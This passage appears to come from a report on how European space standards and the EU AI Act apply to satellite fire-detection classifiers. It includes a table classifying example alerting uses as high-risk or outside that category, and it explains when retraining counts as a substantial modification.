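**ECSS-E-HB-40-02A** is the European space sector's handbook on machine learning, published in November 2024. It is the closest of these documents to York's planned satellite. Like other ECSS handbooks, it is advisory. The binding requirements come from the ECSS standards that a customer writes into the contract. A fire service that relies on a space company's compliance with those standards should still ask for evidence about missed fires, because the classifier can fail while the rest of the satellite works perfectly.

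A buyer should ask which parts of the detector a certificate covers, because a certificate for the conventional code provides no evidence that the network recognises a fire.

### When EU law treats an alerting classifier as high-risk

The EU AI Act imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems, including risk management, data quality, technical documentation, human oversight and accuracy. High-risk systems include those used as safety components in critical infrastructure or to dispatch emergency services. The duties for both categories were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but a July 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

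The Act covers systems whose output is used in the EU, even if the supplier is elsewhere. It therefore covers the Greek wildfire service but not a service used only in Oregon. A threshold algorithm probably falls outside the Act, because the Act's introduction excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. Schroeder's rule could therefore miss the same fire as a neural network without being subject to the same legal duties.

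The amended AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a safety component as one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. Taken alone, this definition could include almost any fire alert.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret the high-risk category narrowly for critical infrastructure. The AI must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, and an EU country must have formally designated the operator as a critical entity. Systems that only inform operators or improve efficiency fall outside the category, and an independent backup that could prevent the harm counts against classifying a system as high-risk.

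An alert falls under the emergency category only if its supplier specifically intends it for deciding when or where to send responders. The table applies the draft to some possible services. Several of the answers are judgements, because the draft does not name satellite detectors.

| Use of the classifier | Likely classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a fire's location; a dispatcher decides what to do | Outside | Informs the decision without deciding where crews go |
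| Recommends how to allocate crews between fires | High-risk | Helps decide when or where to send responders |
| Analyses weather risk so that a commander can position crews in advance | Exempt | Preparatory work that people evaluate and confirm |
| Warns a grid operator of a nearby fire, as one precaution among several | Outside | Resembles the draft's example of a warning to a grid control centre |
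| Automatically shuts down a power line, with no independent backup | High-risk if the operator is a critical entity | Directly protects the line and people near it |
| Monitors a drinking-water dam for movement that could lead to collapse | Probably high-risk if the operator is a critical entity | Detects a direct physical danger |
| Detects movement under a railway | Outside this category | The list includes roads but not railways |
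| Notifies a gas company of methane so that it can cut emissions | Probably outside | Its purpose is to reduce emissions, not to protect the installation |

The law classifies a system by its intended purpose, which includes what the supplier promises in its instructions and advertising, so adding a person to approve each alert would not by itself change the classification. The Greek system might not be high-risk if OroraTech sold its measurements of fire power only as information, but it probably would be if OroraTech advertised them as a ranking of which fires to fight first. A supplier should therefore check that its sales material matches the purpose stated in its safety case.

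The boundary of the high-risk category is less clear for infrastructure. The draft classifies one system that finds anomalies in grid data as high-risk because it supports decisions about critical functions such as shutdowns. It excludes another that finds anomalies for an operator to check, because it only adds to the information the operator uses to make decisions. A satellite classifier that raises an alert about a fire near a power line could fit either description.

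These guidelines are also only a draft, which the Commission published in May 2026, before the amendment changed the definition of a safety component. Adoption was due by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026). Even the final version will not bind the courts, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026). Operators need not disclose that they are critical entities, so suppliers may not know which of their customers are. A company that sells to many infrastructure operators may find it simpler to meet the high-risk requirements for all of them.

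Systems already in service when the duties begin need not meet them unless their design changes significantly. The original Act set a separate deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, which would include a national fire service.

Under the Act, a later change such as retraining counts as a substantial modification if the supplier did not plan for it in the initial assessment and it affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. A supplier that expects to retrain its detector every year should therefore describe the process in the initial assessment, including the tests each new version must pass.
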